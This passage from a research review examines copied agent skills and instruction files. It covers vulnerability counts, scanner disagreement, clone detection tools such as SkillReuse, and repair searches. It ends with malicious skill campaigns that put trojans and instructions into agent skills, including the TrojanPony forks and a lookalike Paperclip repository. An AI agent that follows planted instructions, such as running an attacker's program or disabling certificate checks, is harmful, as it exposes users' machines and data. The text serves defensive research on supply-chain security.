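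| Lefeuvre and colleagues | 432 forks on average, median 5 | 78% before manual checks | Not given |
| Ma and colleagues | 31 unfixed branches on average, in affected projects | 74% | 243 days |

A few originals account for most copies, so an average is a poor guide to how many copies a given file has. The average in the study by Reid, Rahkema and Walden covers only files that had been copied. Of these, 10% had a single copy and 13% had more than a thousand. A direct search will be more useful than any average for counting the copies of a particular instruction file.

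The repair times cover only copies that somebody eventually repaired. The median of under 80 days describes about 3% of the copies in that study, and the rest may never get the fix. Popular projects were slower, with half of the repairs taking more than three years among those with at least 100 GitHub stars. The studies also measured repair times from different starting points. Reid, Rahkema and Walden counted from the original fix or the date of copying, whichever was later. Ma and colleagues counted from the fix on the main branch and excluded repairs made within a day, which were probably automatic.

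New copies can be out of date from the start. He et al. estimated how old files were when someone copied them, using a sample of 690,500 copying events. The median age of configuration files was 91 days, and 31% were more than a year old. An old file isn't necessarily outdated, but people evidently copy versions that are months old, so the number of unsafe copies can keep growing after the author corrects the original. A single search on the day of the correction would miss the later copies.

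## How common flawed and duplicated instruction files are

The studies of copied source code started from flaws that someone had already found and fixed. Research on agent instructions is at an earlier stage. Most studies count either unsafe files or duplicate files, in different samples, and the results depend heavily on what they count.

### Skills with risky patterns

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces. After they removed duplicates, very short skills and dead links, 31,132 remained. Their detector, SkillScan, flagged at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of these (26.1%).

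SkillScan works in three steps:

1. A rule-based scanner searches SKILL.md and any scripts for suspicious text, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it at once. A separate open-source tool, LLM Guard, looks for secret keys, invisible characters and manipulative language.
2. If either tool reports something, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reads the whole skill and judges each type of risk, with a confidence between 0 and 1.
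3. The skill counts as vulnerable if the model confirms a problem with a confidence of at least 0.6. To overrule the rule-based scanner, the model needs at least 0.8.

To check the detector, two researchers labelled 200 skills that the team had not used to write or tune the rules. They judged 63 to be vulnerable. SkillScan caught 52 of these (a recall of 82.5%) and wrongly reported 8 others (a precision of 86.7%). The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, as a standard correction from epidemiology shows:

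true share = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Here p is the share of skills the detector flagged (0.261), r is its recall (0.825), and s is the share of harmless skills it correctly passed (0.942). The result is 26.5%. Allowing for the small test sample and variation in the model's answers, Liu and colleagues estimate that the true figure is between 23% and 30%.

The correction doesn't show whether the labels describe real danger. The team counted 14 patterns in four groups: instructions that manipulate the agent, code that sends data elsewhere, excessive privileges, and risky dependencies. About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of all skills) had only low-severity patterns, such as naming a package without specifying its exact version. Another 8.1% of all skills had medium-severity patterns, and 5.2% had high-severity ones, such as deliberately unreadable code. Security-testing tools were flagged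 especially often (67%), but when the team reviewed 60 of the flagged tools by hand, about two thirds were doing what such a tool is meant to do. For this sort of reason, *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) measures a skill's intent separately from the power it gives an agent.

None of the 14 patterns covers instructions to write insecure code, so a scan based on them could miss the certificate line in the invented rules file. The 26.1% figure includes many harmless skills and leaves out one of the kinds of flaw that matter most for copied instructions.

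### What is left after manual review

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked far more of their results by hand in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. They scanned all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026, looking for mistakes by well-meaning authors rather than malicious skills. Two researchers then spent about two months of working time reviewing the results, including all 3,428 cases from the four main detectors.

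Most of the scan's reports were wrong. It flagged 848 skills whose own code seemed to pass text from the agent into a system command or run it as code, which could let an attacker take over the machine, but only 315 did so. It also flagged 433 skills that seemed to print a password or key where the agent would read it, but only 22 did.

Li and colleagues searched SKILL.md files for twelve risky patterns in installation instructions, such as turning off certificate checks, and found matches in 3,440 skills. They estimate that about 910 of these skills actually contain a risky instruction. One pattern, for exposing secret keys, produced 2,232 of the matches, mainly because it also matched placeholders and security warnings. If a similar text search were used to check repairs, it could report a repaired file as unsafe because its owner had added a warning about the old instruction.

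The team also found 1,555 skills that depend on a package version with a publicly known vulnerability. In only 47 of them could text from the agent reach the vulnerable part of the package. Flaws in the skills' own code were easier to exploit, and the team successfully exploited 21 of the 22 it tried in an isolated test environment.

Malicious skills appear to be much rarer than flawed ones. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills. The researchers ran only the skills that an initial scan had marked as suspicious, so they may have missed some malicious ones.

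| Study | What counted | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Any of 14 risky patterns | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | A high-severity pattern | 31,132 | 5.2% |
| Li and colleagues | A package version with a known vulnerability | 48,682 | 3.2% |
| Li and colleagues | A risky installation instruction in SKILL.md (estimate) | 48,682 | 1.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Agent input reaches a command or runs as code (checked by hand) | 48,682 | 0.6% |
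| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Confirmed malicious behaviour | 98,380 | 0.16% |

### Disagreement between scanners

The scan results that registries show their users vary just as widely. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the scanners used on ClawHub and skills.sh with two others. The share of skills that failed ranged from 3.8% for one scanner on skills.sh to 41.9% for another on ClawHub. Of the 27,111 skills from skills.sh that five scanners all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) also documents disagreement among three scanners on ClawHub.

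Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raise false alarms because they check a skill without the project around it. They took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged and used a language model to compare each skill with the code and documentation in its repository. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is useful evidence about malice but provides little evidence about mistakes, because a rules file that turns off certificate checks may be consistent with its project, especially if the project's code already does the same.

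### Problems in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files

These counts are all for skills. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined the files that agents load at the start of a session, using one file from each of 100 popular GitHub projects. The team collected six smells, or signs of poor design that may cause trouble later, from 14 online articles. They looked for these smells with simple counts and a language model, and one author checked the model's findings.

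The paper reports at least one smell in 91 of the 100 files. The most common, confirmed in 58, was repeating style rules that other tools already enforce. Of the same 100 files, 42 had at least 200 lines, and Anthropic advises staying under that length. The paper's total of 207 smells still includes 24 that the manual check rejected, so the figure of 91 may also be slightly too high.

Few of these smells are security flaws, and the team deliberately left out secret keys because they are not specific to agents. The check confirmed contradictory instructions in 16 files, such as two different folders for the same kind of component. This smell affects repair because someone who adds a safe rule to a copied file without deleting the unsafe one creates the same problem.

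Madatha found text resembling a key or password in the configuration files of 318 out of 10,008 repositories, but had not yet checked the matches by hand. Holzbauer and colleagues searched 238,180 skills for secret keys, tested those they could, and found only 12 that worked.

### Counting identical files

Madatha's study is also the main source on how often people duplicate agent configurations. It covers 10,008 public GitHub repositories, chosen to include both obscure and popular ones, and counts identical files as follows:

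1. Collect every file at certain paths, including CLAUDE.md, Cursor rules, Copilot instructions and everything in a project's .claude folder. Leave out files under 100 bytes.
2. Compute the SHA-256 content hash of each file.
3. Group the files that have the same hash, and keep the groups that span at least two repositories.
4. To adjust for forks, keep only the groups in which at least two of the repositories are not forks.
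5. Divide the number of files in the remaining groups by the number of files collected.

Before adjusting for forks, 5,733 files (18.75%) were duplicates. After the adjustment, 3,075 files (10.06%) in 425 groups were, or about seven files per group, one of which may be the original. The adjustment is incomplete because Madatha had no fork information for about a tenth of the repositories. It also removes only whole groups, so a fork's copy may still count if two unrelated repositories have the same file.

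Madatha presents the 10.06% as evidence about agent configurations, but of the about 30,581 files it is based on, 24,436 are GitHub Actions workflows and only 6,145 are agent configuration files. Workflows are also easy to copy, and Madatha does not report how many of the 3,075 duplicates are workflows. The duplication rate for agent files could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if all the duplicates are workflows, to 50%, if none are. Separating the two kinds of file before the last step would give the actual rate, and Madatha has published the data. Even that rate would not cover AGENTS.md, one of the most widely shared formats, because it was not among the paths.

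Madatha also found 88,517 pairs of matching files, including near-identical ones, and in 75.5% of them the two files belonged to different organisations. This shows that copies do cross between organisations, but not how often a typical file does. The figure isn't adjusted for forks, which usually belong to a different account from the original. The sample also has 9,357 organisations for 10,008 repositories, so two repositories picked at random would nearly always have different owners. Counting pairs gives large groups of copies extra weight too, since 100 copies of one file make 4,950 pairs while two copies make only one.

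Li and colleagues saw less copying between owners on ClawHub. They grouped skills with very similar text and found 2,538 groups of two or more. About a fifth of these groups included different authors. Many people evidently reuse their own skills, which makes repair easier because one person can correct several copies.

### Why hashes miss copies

Suppose the invented rules file tells the agent to start the test server on port 8080. A developer copies the file and changes the number to 8081 because another program already uses 8080. The files now differ by one character and have different hashes, but both still contain the certificate line. If 120 of the 200 projects change the port, a search for the original's hash will find at most 80 copies. Projects that choose the same new port and change nothing else will share a different hash, so they will look like a separate group unrelated to the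 original. Clone detection can find many such copies by comparing the text itself.

Sampling also hides copies, because Madatha could recognise a duplicate only if both files were in the 10,008 repositories, a tiny part of GitHub. If only one of the 200 projects was in the sample, its file would look unique. The count of exact duplicates is therefore a lower bound on how many of the sampled files have a copy somewhere.

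The number of identical files can overstate how many people copied a file from someone else's project, because files can match for other reasons. A setup tool may write the same default file into every project, or a collection may include the same file twice. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and discarded 58,209 because they already had identical contents from another source. Many of these were probably not separate copies, since two of the marketplaces mostly point to repositories on GitHub. Recording each file's repository and path along with its hash helps avoid counting one file twice.

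Duplicates can also distort the counts of flaws. Li and colleagues found 1,350 places where a Python skill asked for an exact package version with a known vulnerability. One author had copied a 127-line package list into 40 skills, which accounted for 1,092 of them. The total therefore reflects mostly one person's mistake rather than a widespread habit. Someone planning repairs needs both the total and the number of distinct files, because there are 40 skills to fix but only one author to contact. Liu and colleagues removed identical skills before scanning, so their 26.1% describes distinct skills and does not show whether people copy unsafe skills more or less than others.

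### How rarely people revise the files

In Madatha's sample of 6,145 agent configuration files, 58.45% had not been edited since the commit that added them, and 74% had no more than two commits. By comparison, only 14% of the workflows had a single commit.

Age explains part of the difference, since the median agent file was four months old and the median workflow was 17 months old. Madatha therefore divided each file's commits by its age in months, which gave a median of 0.4 commits a month for agent files and 0.6 for workflows. Among files created since the start of 2024, the medians were 0.4 and 0.75.

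This adjustment probably makes the gap look too small. It counts the commit that created the file, so a file that has never been revised scores 1.0 at one month old and 0.1 at ten months. This raises the scores of agent files more, because they are younger. Without the first commit, the median agent file has no revisions, whatever its age.

A file with only one commit may be neglected, but it may also be new, need no changes, or be a copy. A pasted file starts with one commit no matter how often the original was revised, so frequent copying alone would produce many files with one commit.

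Other samples have lower shares. Dos Santos and colleagues found that 24 of their 100 files had never changed after creation. All 24 projects had later commits to other files, and two had more than 1,500, so inactivity doesn't explain this. The team calls the problem "init fossilization" because it suspects that an agent's setup command wrote the file and nobody looked at it again. However, their test counted only commits and did not check who or what wrote the file.

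*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64.3% of the skills it studied in GitHub repositories with more than three stars had at least two commits with real changes, which leaves about 36% without a substantial revision. The three studies cover different kinds of file, but their results are consistent with better-known projects maintaining their instructions more. Madatha's sample includes repositories with no stars, while dos Santos and colleagues chose the most popular ones they could find.

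People who revise a skill tend to do it early. Among skills with more than three commits, Huang and colleagues found that 83% of edits came within a week of the previous one and only 6% after more than a month. Someone who copies a new skill in its first few days is therefore likely to miss several changes.

Recent edits are poor evidence that anyone has fixed a flaw. Six months after their first scan, Li and colleagues rechecked the skills still on ClawHub that had contained vulnerable packages. Of these, 55% had a new version, but 88.7% of the known vulnerabilities remained, and skill authors had upgraded or removed the package in only 1.7% of cases.

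Even edits meant to improve security often make no measurable difference. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners on skills before and after 876 such edits. With one scanner, the number of serious warnings fell after 15% of the edits and rose after 13%; with the other, it fell after 11% and rose after 7%. Since scanners agree so little, an unchanged number may only mean that the scanner missed the original problem.

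## Finding modified copies with clone detection

People often edit a skill when they copy it. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) covers 1,126 cases in which developers adapted skills from six popular repositories. They reworded skills so that agents would find them, changed how the agent behaves, or converted the skill for another agent or language. Most of these changes were in SKILL.md. Clone detection can find copies like these, which a search by hash misses, but it also reports some files that nobody copied.

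### The four types of clone

Researchers sort clones by how much the two files differ. The table below applies the definitions in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) to skills. In each example, someone copies a skill for building web services that contains the certificate line from the invented rules file.

| Type | How the files differ | What the person copying the skill does |
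|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only in layout and comments | Adds blank lines and a comment |
| 2 | Also in names and fixed values | Renames the skill and changes port 8080 to 8081 |
| 3 | In whole lines or statements | Deletes the section on logging and adds rules about databases |
| 4 | In nearly all the text, but not in function | Has a model rewrite the skill, so that "turn off certificate checks" becomes "accept whatever identity the server presents" |

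The unsafe instruction survives in all four examples. Removing spaces and comments before computing the hash is enough to catch Type 1 clones, and *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (2023) did this with code snippets. Anyone who does the same with skills should also keep the full file, because an agent that opens a script may follow instructions in its comments.

Types 1 and 2 have precise definitions, but researchers disagree about how much text Type 3 clones must share and how closely Type 4 clones must match in function. Type 4 is also weak evidence of copying, since two people who have never seen each other's work can write different instructions for the same job. *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* leaves out Type 4 for this reason. Someone repairing unsafe copies has more reason to include it, because a model can rewrite a whole skill in seconds and keep the unsafe instruction.

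### How SkillReuse compares two skills

Zhu, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *SkillClone*, describe a detector made for SKILL.md files, which they later renamed SkillReuse. It compares two skills as follows:

1. Split each file into its metadata (such as the name, description and tags), its prose and its blocks of code.
2. Turn each part into a list of numbers with TF-IDF, a standard method that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one file and rare in the others. Compress each list to 256 numbers, so that words which tend to appear together count as related.
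3. Compare the same part of both skills. This gives three similarity scores: m for metadata, p for prose and c for code.
4. Multiply the scores in pairs to get mp, mc and pc.
5. Add a TF-IDF score for the two files as undivided text (t) and a score for how similar they are in shape (s), such as length and number of code blocks.
6. Combine the eight scores with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

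The last step uses this formula:

P(clone) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = b + w₁t + w₂m + w₃p + w₄c + w₅mp + w₆mc + w₇pc + w₈s

The eight weights and the constant b come from fitting the formula to pairs of skills that the researchers had labelled as clones or non-clones. A pair counts as a clone if its probability reaches a chosen threshold.

In one real pair, the first author published a skill for testing whether a website lets users open each other's records, with 26 blocks of code. The second author moved the code into 24 separate files and replaced the body of SKILL.md with links to them, but kept the description and the credit to the first author. The two skills' similarity scores were about 0.95 for metadata, 0.60 for prose and 0.00 for code.

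A simple average of the three scores is 0.52, which looks like a weak match. In SkillReuse, mp is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, and both products involving code are 0. The sum becomes:

z = b + w₁t + 0.95w₂ + 0.60w₃ + 0.57w₅ + w₈s

If w₅ is positive, a match in both metadata and prose raises the probability by more than the two separate scores would. The missing code adds nothing to the sum. However, the formula treats code moved to another file the same as completely different code.

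After SkillReuse reports a clone, it assigns a type using fixed rules. The pair is Type 1 if every part present in both skills scores at least 0.90, and Type 2 if those scores are within 0.20 of one another. It is Type 4 if the prose scores at least 0.50 while the code scores less or is missing, and Type 3 otherwise. The example's scores of 0.95 and 0.60 rule out Type 1, because 0.60 is below 0.90, and Type 2, because they are 0.35 apart. The pair meets the rule for Type 4, so SkillReuse gives it that label, although the second author mostly rearranged the material. Zhu, Guo and Zhang use these labels only as descriptions, and their main results don't depend on them.

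SkillReuse reads only SKILL.md. It can link these two skills, but it can't show whether an unsafe command is still in one of the 24 other files.

### Results on labelled pairs

Zhu, Guo and Zhang tested the detector on 300 pairs of skills, half of them clones. They took 75 of the clone pairs from repositories and their forks, and made the other 75 by altering real skills in one of seven ways, such as renaming things, removing sections or having a language model rewrite the text. Of the 150 pairs that were not clones, 100 contained skills from the same category, such as two for managing servers.

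The study compared SkillReuse with two simpler methods: TF-IDF applied to the whole file, and MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of characters two files share by comparing small samples of those runs. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillReuse | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.939 | 81% |
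| TF-IDF | 0.897 | 0.867 | 0.881 | 67% |
| MinHash | 0.962 | 0.673 | 0.792 | 19% |

All three methods found every Type 1 and Type 2 clone, and even MinHash found 94% of Type 3. A simple, widely available method should therefore be enough to find a copy with a different port number or a few extra rules. SkillReuse is mainly better at finding rewritten copies. It found 46 of the 57 Type 4 clones and missed no clones of the other types.

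These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each method's threshold on the same pairs they used to score it. When they repeatedly fitted SkillReuse to four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, F1 averaged 0.920. When they enlarged the set to 450 pairs, F1 fell to 0.886 and recall on Type 4 clones fell to about 75%, though SkillReuse still scored higher than the simpler methods. Assuming half of the larger set were also non-clones, false matches rose from 7 in 150 non-clone pairs to about 25 in 225.

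The same-category pairs also needed a similarity between 0.15 and 0.45. The upper limit excluded independent skills that closely resemble each other, which a detector is most likely to mistake for copies. Benchmarks for ordinary code have had comparable problems. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) cites work in which a simple model did well on the Type 4 clones in a widely used collection just by matching the names in the code.

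*SkillTrace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used harder non-clones. Some were real skills that did the same job but had separate origins. A language model wrote others from a short task description without seeing the original. The detector compares the wording, the code and the sequence of operations, and reports a pair if any of these is unusually similar. It had an F1 of 0.898 and found 78% of the skills that a model had completely rewritten.

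It also wrongly reported 10% of the real independent pairs and 12% of the pairs with a model-written skill as copies. The 10% is partly by choice, because Chen and colleagues set each of the three thresholds to let through 5% of the real independent pairs. The 12% is more worrying for anyone tracing copies, since agents now write skills themselves. Two people who ask for a skill to fill in PDF forms may get similar files without either having copied the other. Chen and colleagues therefore treat matches as a queue for human review.

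### Clones among 137,470 skills

Zhu, Guo and Zhang then ran SkillReuse on 137,470 skills from SkillsMP, a site that lists skills from public repositories. They counted a pair as a clone only if its probability was at least 0.80, which they describe as a conservative threshold. The results were:

- 91,792 skills (66.8%) had at least one clone.
- There were 1,059,923 clone pairs, and in 95.3% of them the two skills had different authors.
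- 20,016 skills (14.6%) were exact duplicates.

The number of exact duplicates is the most reliable of these figures because it comes from hashes and involves no threshold. This count covers only this site and leaves out one file from each group of identical files, so the share of skills with an identical copy is higher. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reports that about half of all SKILL.md files on GitHub are exact copies.

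The other two results depend on how often SkillReuse links unrelated skills. The 137,470 skills form about 9.4 billion possible pairs. A quick filter removed many of these, and SkillReuse scored the remaining 5.0 billion. If it wrongly linked one in every 10,000 scored pairs, it would produce 500,000 false links, almost half of the 1.06 million links it reported.

The benchmark can't rule out an error rate that low, because it had only 150 unrelated pairs, and even a perfect result on that many is compatible with an error rate of about 2%. In *Per-Component Skill Identity*, Liu, Wu and Li (2026) tested a different detector on 125,678 pairs of harmless skills. It flagged 11 pairs, and all 11 turned out to be genuine reuse. Even that result is compatible with one false match in about 42,000 pairs, which would produce some 225,000 false matches in a collection the size of SkillsMP's.

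SkillReuse found no clone for 45,678 skills, which is some evidence against the worst case. If 940,000 false links were spread evenly, each skill would have almost 14 on average, and practically every skill would have at least one. Under the same assumption, the expected number of skills without a false link is n × e^(−2L/n), where n is the number of skills and L is the number of false links. For at least 45,678 skills to have none, L can't be much more than 76,000, or about 7% of the links reported.

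But the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Most of SkillReuse's false matches in the benchmark were pairs of skills from the same category that used the same technical words. About 1,400 skills on one popular subject form almost a million pairs, so a few crowded subjects could contain many false links while thousands of unusual skills had none. Zhu, Guo and Zhang acknowledge that precision may differ in a collection where nearly all pairs are unrelated. Reading a few hundred random links from the 1.06 million would give a direct estimate of precision.

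In *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this kind of check on whole repositories of skills. They used ssdeep, a hash that gives similar files similar fingerprints, and ignored pairs by the same developer. Of the 20 pairs they read in the most similar band, 15 were real clones, compared with 8 of 20 in the next band. They attribute false matches to causes such as shared templates and standard code.

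### The cluster of 61,651 skills

Zhu, Guo and Zhang also grouped the skills into clusters. Two skills belong to the same cluster if a chain of clone links connects them, even if the two skills don't resemble each other. One cluster contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection.

So many skills are very unlikely to come from one original. More plausibly, chains of partial similarity connect unlike files. For example, a skill for deploying software may resemble one for preparing a release, which may resemble one for writing release notes. The first and last have little in common, but all three end up in the same cluster. A single false link can also merge two large families of real copies.

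Counting each cluster as one idea, the researchers estimate that the skills represent 56,043 distinct ideas, or 2.45 skills per idea. This probably exaggerates how repetitive the collection is, because it treats the cluster of 61,651 skills as a single idea. The largest cluster Kim and colleagues found had 38 repositories, though they studied a much smaller collection and measured similarity differently.

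*SkillCenter* (2026) reports a much lower share from a stricter search of another collection, in which 11.5% of about 217,000 skills belonged to clusters of near-duplicates. The search used MinHash and required an estimated 80% overlap, so it missed paraphrased copies. The gap between 11.5% and 66.8% can't be attributed to the method alone, because the collections are also quite different, and nearly all the repetition *SkillCenter* found was in skills taken from GitHub. Anyone who quotes either figure should still say how similar two skills had to be to count as near copies.

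False matches would raise the share of clone pairs that cross authors, so that share needs the same caution as Madatha's figure for matching files. In an earlier analysis of 20,000 skills, Zhu, Guo and Zhang found 258,000 clone pairs, of which only 40% crossed authors. About 13 of every 10,000 possible pairs were clones, compared with 1.1 in the full analysis. These large differences suggest that the results depend heavily on the sample and the settings.

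Account names can also mislead. In the earlier analysis, 234 of the 236 skills in a repository under the account clawdbot were identical to skills in OpenClaw's repository. The researchers describe this as one author copying another's work wholesale, but Clawdbot is an earlier name for OpenClaw, so both accounts may belong to the same project.

### Following unsafe code through the clones

Clone links are most useful for repair if they lead from one unsafe skill to others. Zhu, Guo and Zhang tested this with 938 skills that contained security-relevant code. In an earlier analysis, they had searched for patterns such as passwords written into the code and commands that give someone remote control of a machine. The 938 skills had 16,587 clone links, which led to 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors.

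The pattern from the seed was still present in 2,676 of the links, or 16%. The paper's introduction describes these as 2,676 skills, but the figure in the results is a number of links. A skill that resembles several seeds has several links, and the related skills averaged 2.6 links each, so the number of skills that kept a pattern could be well below 2,676.

The 16% does not measure retention, because some of the linked skills may never have been copies and so never had the unsafe code. For the same reason, it does not show that people removed the code from the other 84%. If half of the links were false and none of the falsely linked skills had the pattern, retention among the real copies would be 32%. Measuring retention would first require establishing which skills were copies.

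The patterns are not always unsafe either, because some of the skills are for security testing. In the earlier analysis, one popular security-testing skill had 30 clones by 22 authors, and nine of the clones kept the attack code. A registry that removed all 30 would have deleted 21 without the code, along with some that people were using legitimately.

Clone links were even less helpful with ClawHavoc, a campaign that put malicious skills into OpenClaw's registry in January 2026. Only three links from its skills led to another skill with the payload. Zhu, Guo and Zhang recommend using clone links to choose which skills to inspect, not as proof that a skill is vulnerable or malicious.

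### Similar, unsafe and copied files

A similarity score is a poor guide to whether a file is unsafe, because a safe file and an unsafe one may differ by only one line. The detector that Liu, Wu and Li tested fingerprints a skill's instructions, code and list of tools separately. They ran it on 360 skills that two programs had made by inserting attacks into harmless ones. It matched 335 of them (93%) to a harmless skill, so it was good at recognising altered copies.

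The researchers could compare 262 of these skills directly with their clean versions. The instructions differed in 252 cases, but all 252 still scored at least 0.87 for similarity. In many of them, the difference was the line instructing the agent to run the attacker's program.

The detector did much worse with malicious skills from real sources, matching only 3 of 44 to a harmless skill. The other 41 may not have been copies, or the originals may not have been in the collection. Either way, a search for altered versions of known skills would have missed them.

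Similarity doesn't prove copying. Zhu, Guo and Zhang argue that this makes no difference to security, because unsafe code is equally dangerous whether its owner copied it or wrote it. As with Stack Overflow code, that holds for repairing a single file, but the origin matters for contacting owners and estimating spread. An owner who wrote a file independently may dismiss a message about a correction to a skill they have never seen. Counting such files as copies would also overstate how far the original has spread.

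Some matches leave little doubt about copying. Zhu, Guo and Zhang found a pair that shares 260 lines about a specialised scientific subject, and the text is 99.7% identical. A credit to the original author, as in the website-testing skill, is also strong evidence, and so is a fork record. A similar structure or a shared list of commands is much weaker evidence. When Chen and colleagues searched 36,446 public skills for reuse, they did not select pairs by their sequence of operations, because unrelated skills often follow the same general steps.

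A repository's history can show which file is older. Seddik used Git history to date copies of skills across GitHub and checked the results against 1,534 folders in which an installer had recorded the source. The recorded source had the skill before the copy did in 99.1% of cases. But when Seddik's method had to pick the source itself, it chose the recorded one in only 26.7% of cases. It usually chose a large catalogue that held many of the same skills. Dates are therefore good for ruling out candidate sources, but they seldom identify the actual source when many repositories already had the file.

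### Searching from one known file

Someone who has to repair copies of one file doesn't need a map of every clone. Comparing that file with the other 137,469 skills takes 137,469 comparisons instead of 9.4 billion. At one error in 10,000, the search would return about 14 false matches, which a person could read in an afternoon. There may be more if the subject is popular, but the number should stay manageable. The search has four steps:

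1. Hash every known unsafe version of the file, including old ones, and look for identical files. For skills, one place to look is the dataset in Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), *GitSkills*, which gives the repository, path and content hash of 3,797,117 SKILL.md files. It dates from July 2026, so later copies need a fresh search.
2. Search for similar files. MinHash or TF-IDF should find most copies with ordinary edits. Finding rewritten copies takes a tool such as SkillReuse or SkillTrace. SkillTrace uses a language model once for each skill, at a cost of about one cent, or $360 for the 36,446 skills that Chen and colleagues examined.
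3. Inspect each match for the unsafe part, in any wording, and include scripts and linked files. A language model can do the first reading. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a tool for ordinary code that finds functions similar to a vulnerable one and then has a model check whether the flaw is still there. By June 2025, projects had accepted 75 of the fixes that its developers proposed.
4. Check the history of the files that are still unsafe. Compare the date on which each file first appeared with the date of the original, and look for credits, fork records and installer records. If a file is older than the supposed original, the search may have started from a copy.

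The third step should cover every match, whatever its score and whether or not it is a copy. It should also include a check for new problems, since *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* found that a substantial share of edits to copied skills add security-sensitive content. The fourth step can wait if the unsafe instruction is doing damage, because the owner can delete it without knowing where it came from.

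One round of searching may not be enough, because people also copy from copies. Seddik traced a skill called web-design-guidelines to 972 repositories through 12 generations of copying. After several edits, a late copy may differ too much from the original for a search to find it, but it may still resemble an intermediate version. Each copy with new wording should therefore become the starting point for another search, once a person has confirmed that it is a copy. Without that check, the search will drift from one subject to another, as probably happened with the cluster of 61,651 skills.

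## How attackers use copies and forks of agent skills

Most of the copies described so far came from people who wanted a useful file and didn't know part of it was unsafe. Attackers copy working skills so that people will install the payload along with the useful part. They also make many of the copies themselves, so the number of copies doesn't show how many people chose the skill. In 2026, security companies and academic researchers documented several such campaigns on GitHub and in skill registries.

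### Forks that outlive the first account

In July 2026, an attacker began publishing "improved" versions of popular skills on GitHub. AIR Security reported the campaign in late November and named it TrojanPony. Zahn explains in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the copies work like the originals apart from the payload, so users have little reason to suspect them. The original skills are unaffected.

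The account that first published the copies no longer exists. On 26 November, AIR Security still found the malicious files in 487 public repositories. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), gives the breakdown:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Surviving forks of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories for a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
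| Real developer's repositories that the attacker had hijacked | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

Deleting the original left its forks in place, as it does for any public repository on GitHub. The other 74 repositories were not forks of the skills, so anyone who followed only the fork records would have missed them.

ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 50 bots forked the GTA VI project, which would explain all but one of its 51 repositories. The article gives no similar figure for the 413 forks of the skills, so it is less clear who made those. Some may belong to developers who wanted the skills, and others to fake accounts that made them look popular. The fork count also leaves out people who installed a skill without forking it, so it doesn't measure how many people the campaign affected.

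The 20 hijacked repositories belonged to one developer, and one of them had 3,300 stars. The attacker used a stolen access token to add the malicious files. Zahn's advice to install skills only from the author's own repository is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped here because the attacker hijacked the developer's own repositories.

A listing on skills.sh also remained after the account was deleted. Zahn found it on 29 November, with an install command and passing results from three scanners. The listing's address included the deleted account's name, so the command may no longer have worked. Zahn saw the listing firsthand, but all three articles take the count of 487 from AIR Security, so they don't confirm it.

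### Copies that stay clean until people trust them

A copied skill can also be harmless when people first install it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attack on users of Paperclip, an AI tool that comes with its own skills. It happened in five steps:

1. On 2 July 2026, the attacker created a GitHub organisation with almost the same name as the real one and copied all of Paperclip's source code into it.
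2. By 5 July, skills.sh was showing installs of the copied skills, including 2,264 for one of them. The skill files were still identical to the originals.
3. On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository.
4. On 11 July, the attacker placed one malicious file in seven locations, including several skill folders. The skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list that day.
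5. On 2 August, Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

A careful reviewer could have correctly approved the skill files on 5 July, so an approval applies only to the version the reviewer read. The seven malicious files were identical, so one hash is enough to find them all, but deleting one does not remove the others.

Zenity Labs describes the repository as a clone whose files the attacker committed in bulk, so it may not have appeared in GitHub's list of Paperclip's forks.

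By the time of the removal, the skills' counters showed more than 1.7 million installs in total. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of unique users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. On 11 July, the six skills together showed 46,600 installs, and the most popular showed about 7,800, almost the same as the average. This suggests that most installations included all six skills. If that pattern continued, 1.7 million installs would represent about 280,000 installations of the full set. Some of those could be repeat or automated, and some came before the files turned malicious.

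The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks. This is only one campaign, but it suggests that fewer people were checking skills than checking packages.

Zenity Labs warns that copies of the instructions may remain in other repositories and catalogues and on users' machines, but it doesn't estimate how many.

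### Registries that republish malicious projects

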